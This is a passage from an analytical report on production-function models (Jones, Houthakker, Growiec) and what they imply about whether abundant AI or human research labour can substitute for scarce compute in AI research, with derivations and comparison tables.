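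The exponents on compute and labour depend only on the ratio of α to β. An α of 1 and a β of 0.5 would give the same one third and two thirds as Jones's values. The sum of α and β determines how much luck matters and how much a lab gains from further search. When the sum is 7.5, as in Jones's example, ten times as many attempts raise expected progress by 36%. Among labs with the same inputs and number of attempts, one luckier than 90% of the others makes about 1.5 times as much progress as one luckier than only 10%. When the sum is 1.5, ten times as many attempts multiply expected progress by 4.6, and the luckier lab makes nearly eight times as much progress as the unluckier one. Jones notes that studies of patents and scientific productivity typically find tail exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, but chose higher ones to avoid implausibly large jumps in output.

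AI researchers who run short of compute might do better than these formulas suggest. Jones assumes undirected search, in which a lab draws pairs at random and can't aim for a high b. Real researchers can direct their search, so a lab with plenty of labour and few chips would presumably tell its researchers, human or AI, to look for methods that save compute. They might find such methods sooner than they would by drawing at random. How much sooner depends on how well they can tell in advance where to look.

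### Why the rigidity of each technique hardly matters

So far every technique has been Leontief, which is an extreme assumption. A real research method usually allows some substitution between compute and labour. For example, researchers can use some extra labour to check a training run more closely, and save some compute by stopping it sooner if it is going badly.

If each technique has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 0, adding labour alone raises its yield somewhat, but only up to a ceiling. The technique can still yield more than y only if bK and aL are each at least some fixed fraction of y. Doubling both a and b still doubles its yield, as it would for a Leontief technique. The chance that it yields more than y is therefore still K^β × L^α / y^(α+β) times a constant, at least for large enough y. The technique's flexibility affects only the constant, so the exponents on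 compute and labour stay the same, and the lab's overall elasticity of substitution is still 1.

If a lab has a full menu of techniques, the flexibility of each one doesn't affect the result. A more flexible technique loses less when used at the wrong ratio of compute to labour, but the lab can always pick a technique that suits its ratio. Jones's algebra for the menu works for any technique with constant returns to scale and an elasticity of substitution below 1.

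Jones also checked this by simulation, using techniques with an elasticity of one half and the same α and β as before. In each of 1,000 rounds, the computer drew a new set of techniques, 500 on average, and picked a ratio of capital to labour at random. It then found the highest output per worker possible at that ratio, using either one technique or a combination of two. Allowing combinations relaxes another of the proof's simplifications, that a producer can use only one technique at a time. If the theory is right, a plot of the logarithm of output per worker against the logarithm of capital per worker should be a straight line with a slope of one third, the exponent on capital.

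The estimated slope was 0.325 (standard error 0.006), within about one and a half standard errors of the prediction. The line accounted for 73% of the variation in output. Most of the rest was probably luck, since every round used a different set of techniques and some sets were better than others. Jones's 2003 draft reported a similar slope of 0.336 from a single set of 300 Leontief techniques, but that is weaker evidence because Jones calculated it from only two of them.

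These simulations confirm that the mathematical result still holds with more realistic techniques. They can't show that real techniques follow Pareto distributions, because Jones programmed those distributions in. They also show that Cobb-Douglas describes averages, and that the history of any one producer can look rather different. When Jones followed a single simulated economy for 100 years, it found more than a million techniques but used only a few of them. Output rose along one technique's curve for a while, then jumped when a better technique replaced it. Capital's share of income varied widely, even though the theory predicts a constant share on average. An AI lab that fitted the model perfectly could therefore look rigid for long periods between changes of method.

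### One best method or many limited projects

Jones credits Houthakker with the insight that Pareto distributions can produce a Cobb-Douglas function. But Houthakker adds up the output of many units with limited capacity, while Jones takes the single best technique and uses it for everything.

The formulas are easy to compare if we write α and β for the tail exponents in both models:

| | Houthakker | Jones |
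|---|---|---|
| Exponent on compute | β/(α+β+1) | β/(α+β) |
| Exponent on labour | α/(α+β+1) | α/(α+β) |
| **With α = 1 and β = 1:** | | |
| Progress after doubling both inputs | 1.59 times | 2 times |
| Progress after a thousandfold rise in labour | 10 times | 32 times |
| **With α = 5 and β = 2.5:** | | |
| Progress after doubling both inputs | 1.84 times | 2 times |
| Progress after a thousandfold rise in labour | 58 times | 100 times |

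The extra 1 in Houthakker's formulas comes from the capacity limits, which cause decreasing returns to scale. In Jones's model, a lab with twice the compute and twice the labour can do twice as much of the same work, so returns to scale are constant, as Posada assumed. If the lab also makes twice as many attempts to find techniques, its progress more than doubles, because a better technique improves everything it does.

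The models differ most when tails are heavy, meaning the tail exponent is low, because a few units are then far better than the rest and it matters a great deal whether a lab can use them for everything. When the exponent is high, most units are fairly similar, so the next best is nearly as good as those already running and the capacity limits matter little.

Houthakker's proof relies on the units being Leontief, because this makes the aggregate depend only on the Pareto distributions. In Jones's proof, the shape of the individual technique drops out of the result with almost no extra assumptions.

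Jones's model suits the choice of general methods in AI research. Forethought lists several that a lab could develop with abundant cognitive labour, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping them early wherever possible. A method that doubles the progress per unit of compute does so in every experiment that uses it. Forethought cites Jones to support its point about alternative routes to better AI. It calls this a "strongest link" view, as opposed to a "weakest link" view, in which the scarcest input always limits progress. Jones's model contains both, because each technique is only as good as its scarcer input, but the lab is as good as its best technique.

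Jones's model doesn't fit individual experiments, because a lab gains little by repeating them. For example, a tiny experiment on the learning rate, which sets how much an AI model changes at each training step, has a very high b if it leads to a large improvement. Counting that experiment as a technique would make the lab look far more flexible than it is, so it belongs in Houthakker's model.

Many methods lie between these extremes because they work for some questions but not others. A method that predicts a large model's accuracy from small ones, for example, may not help a lab find out how the large model behaves over a long task. If each method suits only a limited set of questions, methods have capacity limits too, and a lab that has used its best method wherever it works must turn to a worse one. The returns to extra labour would then be closer to Houthakker's.

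Constant returns are also doubtful for research, even with a method that works everywhere, because two teams using it at the same time will sometimes discover the same thing. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising the combined contribution of compute and labour to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply progress by 10 in Jones's main example, instead of by 100. This makes research respond less to both compute and labour, but the penalty applies to them equally, so the elasticity of substitution between them remains 1 and progress still has no ceiling.

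## How far does the flexibility reach, and when does it appear?

The lab with three methods stopped gaining from extra labour once it reached the end of its list. Jones's formula has no such stopping point, but a lab knows only a finite number of techniques at any given time, so its ceiling is its stock of compute multiplied by the highest b among them.

### Where a finite list runs out

Jones did not publish a formula for this ceiling, but we can derive one from the lower bounds on a and b in the model. As before, choose units so that the smallest possible a and b are both 1. Suppose a lab has much more labour than compute, and take some amount of progress y that lies between K and L. A technique yields more than y if aL and bK are both above y. The labour condition always holds, because a is at least 1 and L is already above y. That leaves only the compute condition, which has a chance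 of K^β / y^β, and labour has dropped out of the formula. Among N techniques, one on average yields more than y when N × K^β / y^β equals 1, so the typical ceiling is

K × N^(1/β)

The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a typical output, in the same sense, of (N × K^β × L^α)^(1/(α+β)). Setting this equal to the ceiling gives L/K = N^(1/β). The same argument with the inputs swapped shows that a lab with very little labour can't make more than L × N^(1/α). The Cobb-Douglas result therefore holds, in typical values, only while

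N^(−1/α) < L/K < N^(1/β)

At the upper end of this range, the lab already uses a technique with an a of about 1 and cannot trade any more a for a higher b.

With 500 techniques and Jones's exponents (α = 5, β = 2.5), the range runs from 0.29 to 12 units of labour per unit of compute. If a lab starts with equal amounts of both, ten times the labour multiplies its progress by 4.6, and twelve times the labour by 5.2. After that, more labour adds nothing. The formula alone gives a 100-fold gain from a thousandfold rise in labour, but this lab gets about a twentieth of that. It would need about 30 million techniques to use the whole rise, because N^(1/β) would have to be 1,000.

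The tail exponent for compute therefore matters twice, because it sets both the exponent on labour and the distance over which that exponent applies. With α still at 5:

| β | Labour per unit of compute at which gains stop (500 techniques) | Gain from unlimited labour (500 techniques) | Gain from unlimited labour (1 million techniques) | Techniques needed to use a thousandfold rise in labour fully |
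|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.9 times | 4 times | 1 quadrillion |
| 2.5 | 12 | 5.2 times | 40 times | 30 million |
| 1 | 500 | 180 times | 100,000 times | 1,000 |

Jones mentions tails with exponents around 1 for patents and scientific productivity. If compute needs in AI research had a tail that heavy, the limit would hardly matter in practice. With a thinner tail, a lab would hit the limit early.

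Jones's own simulations fit this range. The 2003 draft plots 300 simulated techniques with α at 4, β at 2 and both lower bounds at 1. The plot covers ratios of labour to capital from about 0.2 to 20, and the formula gives 0.24 to 17. The later test with 1,000 rounds, which found a slope of 0.325, could not have revealed the limit. In each round, Jones picked a ratio of capital to labour between the lowest and the highest that any technique in that round was suited to, so the test never left the range. (That simulation set the smallest b at 0.2, which shifts the range but leaves it equally wide.)

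Even inside the range, the flexibility comes from very few techniques. A lab never needs a technique if another one has both a higher a and a higher b. When a and b are independent, whatever their distributions, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N techniques out of N remain once these are excluded. A lab with 500 techniques therefore covers a 42-fold range of input ratios with about 7 of them, and a lab with a million would need about 14.

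How much a lab gains from extra labour also depends on where it starts in the range. At the bottom, it can use a 42-fold rise in labour before its gains stop, but at the top even the first extra researcher adds nothing. Nobody has measured the lower bounds for AI research, so we can't say where a real lab stands. We would also see little warning in its accounts, because inside the range average output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula and each input keeps a constant share of spending until extra labour becomes useless. An economist could estimate an elasticity of 1 from years of good data and still not know whether the next tenfold rise in labour would help.

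### Before and after techniques adjust

So far we have assumed that a lab switches to its best technique at once. In Jones's 2003 draft, the elasticity of substitution is below 1 in the short run, while firms keep their current technique, and 1 in the long run, after they have found techniques that suit their new inputs. Jones proposed this to reconcile two sets of facts about whole economies. Equipment had been getting cheaper for decades while growth stayed steady, which implies an elasticity of 1. But most estimates were below 1, and capital's share of income drifted over time, which it shouldn't do under Cobb-Douglas.

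In this report's notation, the draft's production function is

Y = (s × (K/K\*)^ρ + (1−s) × (L/L\*)^ρ)^(1/ρ) × K\*^s × (A\* × L\*)^(1−s)

K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labour that are "appropriate" to the current technique, A\* is the technique's productivity, and ρ is negative. The first part is a CES function, which determines how output changes when a lab changes its inputs but keeps its technique. When K equals K\* and L equals L\*, this part equals 1 and only the Cobb-Douglas part remains. If the lab switches to a technique that suits its new inputs, K\* and L\* change and output follows the Cobb-Douglas part.

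This example uses equal weights (s = 0.5) and a ρ of −1, which is an elasticity of 0.5, with everything starting at 1. Multiplying labour by ten immediately raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. After techniques adjust, L\* is 10 and output is √10, or about 3.2.

| Labour | Output with the old technique | Output after techniques adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
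| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 |

The old technique has a ceiling of 2. Whether techniques have adjusted hardly matters for a small increase in labour, but it makes a 16-fold difference for a thousandfold increase.

In the draft, Jones doesn't specify how long the adjustment takes. Jones gives no rule for how quickly K\* and L\* follow K and L, and calls the function only one possible account of why short-run and long-run elasticities differ. In the draft's simulation, the number of techniques grows by 10% a year whatever firms do. At that rate, it would take about 110 years to get from 500 techniques to the 30 million that a thousandfold rise in labour requires. The 2004 version replaces the contrast between short run and long run with one between a "local" production function, for one technique, and a "global" one, for the whole menu, which involves no passage of time.

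Some of the draft's data suggest that the ordinary economy adjusts slowly, if that adjustment is what moves capital's share of income. In American car manufacturing, capital's share fell from 41% in 1960 to 22% in 1996, while in agriculture it rose from 25% to 42%. Other forces, such as changes in workers' bargaining power, could also explain these shifts.

In *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019) built this idea into a model that gives the speed of adjustment. Firms choose from a menu like Jones's, but moving along it is costly. Using quarterly US data for 1948 to 2013, they estimated that changing the ratio of a to b by 1% in one quarter costs about 0.1% of output. Under their formula, a 10% change in one quarter costs nearly 10% of output, and doubling the ratio in a quarter would cost almost all of it. Firms therefore adjust over several years.

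This changes how we should read the estimates behind the compute bottleneck objection. León-Ledesma and Satchi argue that the usual American estimates of the elasticity, between 0.4 and 0.7, are averages over a period in which firms are still adjusting. To check this, they simulated an economy with an elasticity of 0.2 at first and 1 in the long run, and a standard estimation method applied to the simulated data gave 0.6. On this reading, the 0.7 estimate for manufacturing is too high for the first months after a large increase in labour and too low for the long run. With an elasticity of 0.2 and equal weights, unlimited labour would at first raise output by only 19%.

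### Could AI workers reorganise research in weeks?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, used Jones's 2003 draft to answer the objection. Davidson expects that if millions of AI researchers suddenly joined a lab, progress wouldn't speed up much at first, and the objection would hold until the lab had reorganised its research around abundant cognitive labour. The hard ceiling would then be gone. Reorganising might take years or decades in an ordinary economy, but he suggests that fast-thinking AI workers could do it in days or weeks, so an observer would see an elasticity close to 1 almost from the start. He doesn't rely on this argument alone, and puts the most likely value of ρ between −0.2 and 0, which still allows a ceiling.

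The speed of adjustment also matters in Davidson's later work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

"Days or weeks" is plausible for part of the adjustment, because a lab that already knows a suitable method only has to rewrite its code, change its schedules and reassign its researchers. León-Ledesma and Satchi's cost estimates reflect an economy of factories and human staff, and there is little reason to expect the same costs for software. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without years of training. Trammell expects this could produce a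 large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

Trammell observes that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten these sequences of dependent steps. Suppose an experiment runs for two weeks, and researchers need another two weeks to plan it and interpret the results. If they think 30 times as fast, their part takes about half a day, but the full round only shrinks from 28 days to about 14.5. A method that needs five rounds of testing, each based on the last, would still take more than ten weeks.

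Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI similarly argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many of the best researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. This limit on speed would apply even if labour could perfectly replace compute in the long run.

Trammell's main argument goes further. With today's tools, only so many researchers can divide up work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Better tools would raise that number, but developing them is also research and is subject to the same limits. If the number of AI researchers grows faster than these tools improve, a lab might never finish reorganising, and its techniques would always suit a smaller workforce than it has. In terms of Jones's function, L\* would keep rising but never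 reach L.

Researchers in the industry expect at least the initial bottleneck that Davidson describes. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The main finding was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. This doesn't settle who is right about the long run, because Davidson and the sceptic both predict a bottleneck at the beginning.

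A lab's recent history may also make the change harder. The growth rates Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI since late 2022 work out at about 3.7-fold a year for spending on compute and 2.3-fold for staff, so spending on compute per employee rose by more than half each year. A list of methods drawn up in those years probably favours methods that save researchers' time over ones that save compute.

### What it takes to find a new method

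Davidson's argument depends on labs finding new techniques as well as switching quickly between known ones. With 500 techniques and Jones's exponents, even a lab that switched perfectly would gain only about fivefold from unlimited labour. How long it takes to find new techniques depends on which resources the search uses.

In Jones's model, the search for new techniques uses no capital. The techniques arrive from outside the model at a steady rate, and the 2004 version suggests thinking of them as the work of researchers alone. This is a fair simplification for a national economy, where machines mostly make goods. But in AI research, a new method is usually a better way of running or interpreting experiments, and testing it takes experiments. For example, a lab that thinks it can predict the results of large training runs from tiny ones has to compare its predictions with some large runs.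 If it has no records of suitable ones, it needs new runs, which use the same scarce compute the method is supposed to save.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives an example of how small experiments can mislead. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs when it relates words to one another. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem, and its benefits weren't obvious. It became important only as models grew. A lab that judged ideas solely by small experiments could easily have discarded it, and might not have discovered the mistake without running a larger model.

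The compute cost of search can make a great difference to how much a lab gains. Suppose a lab found its 500 techniques over the past year, testing each with one experiment, and now gets a thousand times the labour. Its compute stays the same, both for the search and for the rest of its research. A year later, its progress compared with the start would be as follows, again with α at 5 and equal amounts of labour and compute at the start:

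| What the search requires | Techniques after a year | Progress if β is 2.5 | Progress if β is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new techniques found | 500 | 5 times | 180 times |
| An experiment for every candidate | 1,000 | 7 times | 350 times |
| An experiment for one candidate in 100 | 50,500 | 33 times | 680 times |
| Labour only | 500,500 | 83 times | 1,000 times |

When β is 2.5, a lab that has to test every candidate gains less than a tenth as much as one that can search by thought alone. When β is 1, it gains about a third as much, because some of its existing techniques need very little compute.

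The third row shows how extra labour could help with the search itself. Researchers may be able to reject most candidates by working through the theory or checking them against the results of old experiments, and save new experiments for the most promising. The figures are calculated on the assumption that researchers never reject a good method by mistake, which is optimistic, as multi-query attention shows. Still, a lab with a huge amount of cognitive labour could examine each candidate very carefully.

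Davidson also mentions an extreme case, credited to Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI workers do a neural network's calculations in their heads, so that labour replaces experimental compute entirely. Davidson grants that this isn't feasible. AI workers run on chips themselves, and doing the calculations this way would take far more chips than running the experiment.

A lab needs to test a method only once because it can then reuse it. Using two months' worth of compute to validate a method would be worthwhile if the method halved the compute needed for each later unit of progress. So the compute needed to search for compute-saving methods may delay the move to them without preventing it.

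The delay can grow, however. To double its highest b, a lab needs 2^β times as many attempts in total, which is 5.7 times as many when β is 2.5. If every attempt takes the same amount of compute and the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling takes 5.7 times as long as the one before. Better methods might also reduce the compute needed to test further methods. If the compute for each test halved each time the highest b doubled, each doubling would still take 2.8 times as long as the last when β is 2.5. With the same reduction and a β of 1, every doubling would take the same time, so fast-thinking AI workers could keep raising the highest b at a steady rate with no extra chips.

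Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that could replace some of this guesswork. It would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group innovates. The result would depend heavily on how long the trial ran. Over a month, a low-compute group could do little more than switch to methods it already knew, so the trial would measure something close to the short-run elasticity. Over a year or two, the group might develop new methods that suited its budget. If it then caught up with better-equipped groups, the organisers would also need to check whether it had found those methods with its own compute or borrowed them from groups that had enough compute to test them.

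## What if ideas are not spread as the result requires?

Finding more techniques helps a lab replace compute with labour only if some of them need less compute relative to labour. Jones guarantees this by drawing each technique's a and b independently from Pareto distributions. The result depends both on a and b varying independently and on how quickly very high values become rare.

### Better techniques with the same proportions

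Suppose techniques differ only in quality. They all need compute and labour in the same proportion, and a technique of quality q gets q times as much progress from each, so that a = q × a₀ and b = q × b₀. The technique then yields

min(q × b₀ × K, q × a₀ × L) = q × min(b₀ × K, a₀ × L)

and the best technique yields

Y = (highest q) × min(b₀ × K, a₀ × L)

This is a Leontief function, whatever the distribution of q. If q has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, ten times as many attempts typically lead to ten times as much progress, but adding labour to a lab that already uses all its compute adds no progress. Mixing techniques doesn't help either, because the weaker one gets less from both inputs.

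The same is true of Houthakker's projects. A lab would fund the best projects first, but if every project uses compute and labour in the same ratio, the whole portfolio does too, and extra labour sits idle.

Some real improvements are like this. Software that spots failed training runs early saves both chips and the time researchers would have spent puzzling over bad results. If it halves how much of each the same research needs, research becomes twice as productive and exactly as rigid as before.

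If techniques differ only a little in the proportions of compute and labour they need, research is only a little flexible. Suppose every technique a lab finds is a better or worse version of one of the three methods from the first example, which need compute and labour in ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10. If the best version of each is equally good, extra labour can at most triple the progress of a lab that starts with equal amounts of compute and labour. Searching for more techniques raises the lab's output, but extra labour can still at most triple it.

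### When good techniques save both inputs

Most sets of techniques probably lie somewhere between identical proportions and complete independence. The economist Jakub Growiec, in *A new class of production functions*, kept Jones's Pareto distributions but let a and b depend on each other, through a formula that statisticians call the *Clayton copula*. When both tail exponents equal α and both minimum values are 1, the formula is

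chance that a exceeds x and b exceeds z = (x^(αδ) + z^(αδ) − 1)^(−1/δ)

The parameter δ measures the dependence. As δ approaches 0, the draws become independent. When δ is positive, techniques with high a also tend to have high b.

A technique yields more than y if a is above y/L and b is above y/K. If we put these values into the formula and ask which y one technique in N exceeds, as we did for the ceiling earlier, we get

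Y = (N^δ + 1)^(1/(αδ)) × (K^(−αδ) + L^(−αδ))^(−1/(αδ))

This is a CES function with ρ = −αδ, so the elasticity of substitution is

σ = 1/(1+αδ)

When α and δ both equal 1, about half of the techniques with a b above 100 also have an a above 100, compared with one in a hundred if the draws were independent. The elasticity falls from 1 to one half. With 500 techniques and 1 unit each of compute and labour, the lab typically makes 250 units of progress, compared with 22 if the draws were independent. Unlimited labour raises progress to the same ceiling of 500 in both cases, so it multiplies progress by 22 when a and b are independent but only by 2 when they are dependent, even though a and b each have the same Pareto distribution in both cases.

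As δ grows without limit, σ falls to zero, which is the quality-only case again. If the two tail exponents differ, the function usually has no simple formula. It belongs to a wider class that Growiec calls "Clayton–Pareto", which includes both the CES and the Cobb-Douglas functions.

The dependence between a and b can also be negative. A lab might replace a large sweep of training runs with weeks of careful analysis, which uses less compute but more labour. If techniques with a high b usually had a low a, σ would be above 1, and labour could replace compute more easily than in Jones's model. But Growiec points out that progress then eventually runs out, because every further gain in a has to lower b.

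In an earlier version of *A New Class of Production Functions*, Growiec (2006) noted that Jones gives no reason for assuming that a and b are independent, and that there is no empirical evidence on how they depend on each other. For AI research, this gap is probably more serious than the exact shape of the tails, since many good ideas plausibly save both inputs.

### Thinner tails

Now keep a and b independent but make very high values rarer. In a *Weibull distribution*, with suitable units, the chance of exceeding x is

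e^(−x^c)

where c is the *shape parameter* and a lower c means a heavier tail. When c is 1, this is the exponential distribution. Records drawn from it behave more like heights than incomes. If the best b so far is 6, a technique that beats it has a 74% chance of beating it by more than 5%. If the best so far is 60, that chance is 5%.

A technique yields more than y with a chance of exp(−(y/K)^c − (y/L)^c). Setting this equal to 1/N gives

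Y = (ln N)^(1/c) × (K^(−c) + L^(−c))^(−1/c)

This is again a CES function, now with ρ = −c and σ = 1/(1+c), as Growiec (2008), in *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities*, found by a different route. When c is 1, it simplifies to

Y = ln N × KL/(K+L)

and σ is one half. A lab with 500 techniques and 1 unit each of compute and labour typically makes 3.1 units of progress. Unlimited labour would raise that to 6.2, so it at most doubles output.

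Searching for more techniques doesn't change this multiple. The number of techniques appears only in a factor in front of the formula, so it raises output by the same proportion at every ratio of inputs. The effect is also small, since going from 500 techniques to a million multiplies progress by only 2.2. But in Jones's model, a lab that finds more techniques also widens the range over which it can use extra labour.

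The value of c makes a large difference. These figures again assume equal amounts of compute and labour at the start:

| Shape parameter (c) | Elasticity of substitution | Gain from ten times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour | Gain from a million techniques instead of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 54 times |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 7.4 times |
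| 1 | 0.50 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

Growiec also proved the converse. If a and b are independent and firms choose from a menu like Jones's, a Cobb-Douglas function implies Pareto distributions, and a CES function with σ below 1 implies Weibull distributions with the same c for both inputs. An elasticity of 0.7 that held over many orders of magnitude would imply a c of about 0.43.

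With Weibull draws, the flexibility of each technique affects the overall elasticity, unlike in Jones's model. If each technique has an elasticity of one half instead of zero, and c is 1, Growiec's formula gives an overall elasticity of two thirds. With unlimited labour, switching techniques can then double output and adjusting within a technique can double it again, for a fourfold gain. The flexibility of each technique also matters when Pareto draws depend on each other, and Growiec criticised Jones for suggesting that the shape of individual techniques never matters.

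### Working backwards in Houthakker's model

David Levhari asked the same reverse question about Houthakker's model in 1968. As Growiec recounts, Levhari showed that a Cobb-Douglas industry implies Houthakker's Pareto distribution, and then found the distribution that yields a CES industry. That distribution differs from Growiec's Weibull because Houthakker's model adds up many units of limited capacity, while Growiec's compares techniques and uses only the best one.

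An example with σ at one half shows how Levhari's answer works. Suppose a lab's fixed compute allows projects worth 2 units of progress in total. No project needs less than half a unit of labour per unit of progress, and the capacity that needs more than x is √(2/x). The lab funds the projects that need the least labour first. With L units of labour it makes

Y = 2L/(1+L)

which is 1 when L is 1 and never reaches 2.

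The labour needs in this example follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of one half. In Houthakker's own model, output per unit of labour follows a Pareto distribution instead. So a Pareto distribution can lead to a CES function if it describes the inputs projects need, or to a Cobb-Douglas function if it describes their output per unit of input. A heavy tail in the inputs that research projects need therefore wouldn't by itself show that research is flexible.

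### Is research only as good as its weakest part?

Growiec (2013), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, gives a reason to expect Weibull distributions. A modern technology has many parts, and one bad part can ruin it, as a cheap seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose each of n parts has a quality drawn at random, and the whole is only as good as the worst. The whole exceeds x only if every part does. If a part has a small chance f × x of falling below a small x, the chance that all n exceed it is

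(1 − f × x)^n ≈ e^(−n × f × x)

This is an exponential distribution, which is a Weibull with c equal to 1, so σ is one half with Leontief techniques. The result holds for many distributions of the parts. It also holds if the parts differ in difficulty or if solving one problem helps somewhat with neighbouring ones.

Growiec lists Pareto-distributed parts among the cases that lead to the exponential, but this holds only in the limit and after rescaling. If each part has a tail exponent of 1 and a minimum of 1, the chance that all n parts exceed x is (1/x)^n, so the smallest part follows exactly a Pareto distribution with an exponent of n. Its gap above 1, suitably rescaled, approaches an exponential as n grows.

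The elasticity stays at 1 in this case, as in Jones's result, but in practice research is even less flexible than with the exponential. With ten parts, α and β are both 10. A lab with 500 techniques and equal inputs then stops gaining once its labour reaches 1.9 times the present level, so even unlimited labour raises its progress by only 36%. In both cases, research is rigid because many parts must all work, and this cannot be seen from the elasticity alone.

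Compute needs have a similar effect because they add up. A method with five steps needs very little compute only if all five steps do. If each step's progress per unit of compute has a tail exponent of 1, the exponent for the whole method is 5.

Growiec supports this description of research by citing the growing complexity of inventions, the increasing amount researchers have to learn, and the rise of collaboration. Growiec also cites estimates that put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1, though León-Ledesma and Satchi explain those estimates by slow adjustment. But Growiec concedes that strengths in one part of a design can often make up for flaws in another. In AI research, a bug in the training code can make an experiment worthless, but a lab can sometimes compensate for mediocre data with a better training method. If a technique has only a few parts, or if those parts can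 replace one another, the argument for Weibull no longer holds.

Growiec's online appendix to the 2013 paper gives a rival explanation for Pareto distributions. It treats ideas as simple and counts a new one only if it passes a high threshold. Values above such a threshold approach a form of Pareto distribution, but the appendix assumes that the original draws already have a roughly power-law tail. It therefore explains why a roughly Pareto tail would become more exact, but not why the tail would be heavy in the first place.

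The 2013 paper also covers the case where researchers repeat simple projects and keep the best result, so that a and b follow Fréchet distributions. Growiec derives an elasticity above 1 for this case but considers the case less plausible than the Weibull one. The derivation uses a menu of pairs (a, b), each with the same chance that a random technique falls *below* it on both counts. But a lab looking for its best technique cares about the chance that a technique is *above* a given pair on both counts. By that measure, Jones's calculation gives an elasticity close to 1 when there are many techniques, because the upper tail of a Fréchet distribution is nearly Pareto.

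### The evidence for Pareto tails

The best theoretical argument for Pareto tails comes from growth economics. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and improvements get harder to find as technology advances. According to Jones's summary, such search produces steady exponential growth only if the distribution researchers draw from has a Pareto upper tail.

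Suppose the total number of attempts grows tenfold every few decades. Each tenfold increase multiplies the best technique's productivity by the same factor, 10^(1/α), with Pareto draws, whereas it adds only 2.3 units with exponential draws, so the growth rate then slows towards zero as productivity rises.

Jones also cites direct evidence. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) found that a Pareto distribution accurately describes the values of German and American patents worth more than 100,000 Deutschmarks or $500,000. Lotka (1926) found that the number of publications per scientist follows a Pareto distribution, and later work confirmed this in many fields, including economics. In a small sample, Huber (1998) found some evidence of the same pattern in patents per inventor.

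All this evidence concerns quality. A patent's value, a scientist's output and the productivity in Kortum's model are each a single number, and none of them measures the ratio of compute to labour that a technique needs. If every technique needed the same ratio, σ would be zero, but patent values could still follow a Pareto distribution and growth could still be steady.

The evidence for the tails is also mixed. Jones reports that studies often can't tell a Pareto distribution from a *lognormal* one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The lognormal seems to fit the whole range of patent values better. The difference is hard to see because a lognormal tail thins so gradually. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 2.3% of values start at 55 times the median, where the tail falls like a Pareto with an exponent of 1.2. At 400 times the median, which about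 one value in 740 exceeds, the exponent has risen only to 1.6.

The choice of distribution matters more for a lab with many techniques. The table compares several distributions for a lab that starts with equal amounts of compute and labour. For the lognormal, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.

| How a and b vary | Gain from unlimited labour, 500 techniques | Gain from unlimited labour, 1 million techniques | Gain from a million techniques instead of 500 |
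|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions, Pareto quality (exponent 1) | None | None | 2,000 times |
| Pareto (exponents 1), dependent with δ = 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2,000 times |
| Exponential, independent | 2 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| Lognormal, independent | 3.3 times | 5.3 times | 4 times |
| Pareto (exponents 5), independent | 1.9 times | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Pareto (exponents 1), independent | 22 times | 1,000 times | 45 times |

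In the first two rows, search produces enormous gains, but extra labour adds hardly anything. A history of spectacular discoveries is therefore weak evidence that labour can replace compute. The exponential and Pareto distributions with exponents of 5 give nearly the same results with 500 techniques, although their elasticities are one half and 1. Their results differ clearly only when the number of techniques increases greatly.

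### Growth without Pareto tails

The growth argument has also weakened since Jones first used it. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) showed that search can produce exponential growth without Pareto tails if new ideas are combinations of old ones. The number of combinations then grows so fast that even thin-tailed draws keep yielding large improvements.

For instance, if a recipe can include or leave out each of 100 ingredients, there are 2^100 possible recipes, or about 10^30. If the quality of each recipe is an independent draw from an exponential distribution, the best has a quality of about ln(2^100), or 69. With 200 ingredients, it is about 139. The best recipe's quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if that number grows at a steady percentage rate, quality does too. Steady growth is therefore no longer good evidence that ideas have Pareto tails.

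This rescues growth, but it doesn't automatically rescue Cobb-Douglas. Suppose each recipe's a and b are independent exponential draws. With n ingredients, N is 2^n, and the earlier formula becomes

Y = 0.69 × n × KL/(K+L)

Progress can now grow exponentially, but the elasticity is still one half, and unlimited labour at most doubles output. Combination helps more with lognormal draws, where unlimited labour multiplies progress by about 34 with 10^30 recipes, compared with 5.3 with a million techniques.

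Nobody seems to have shown that combining ideas leads to a Cobb-Douglas function in general. Jones's theorem is about the best value of a single quantity, but substitution depends on how a and b vary together.

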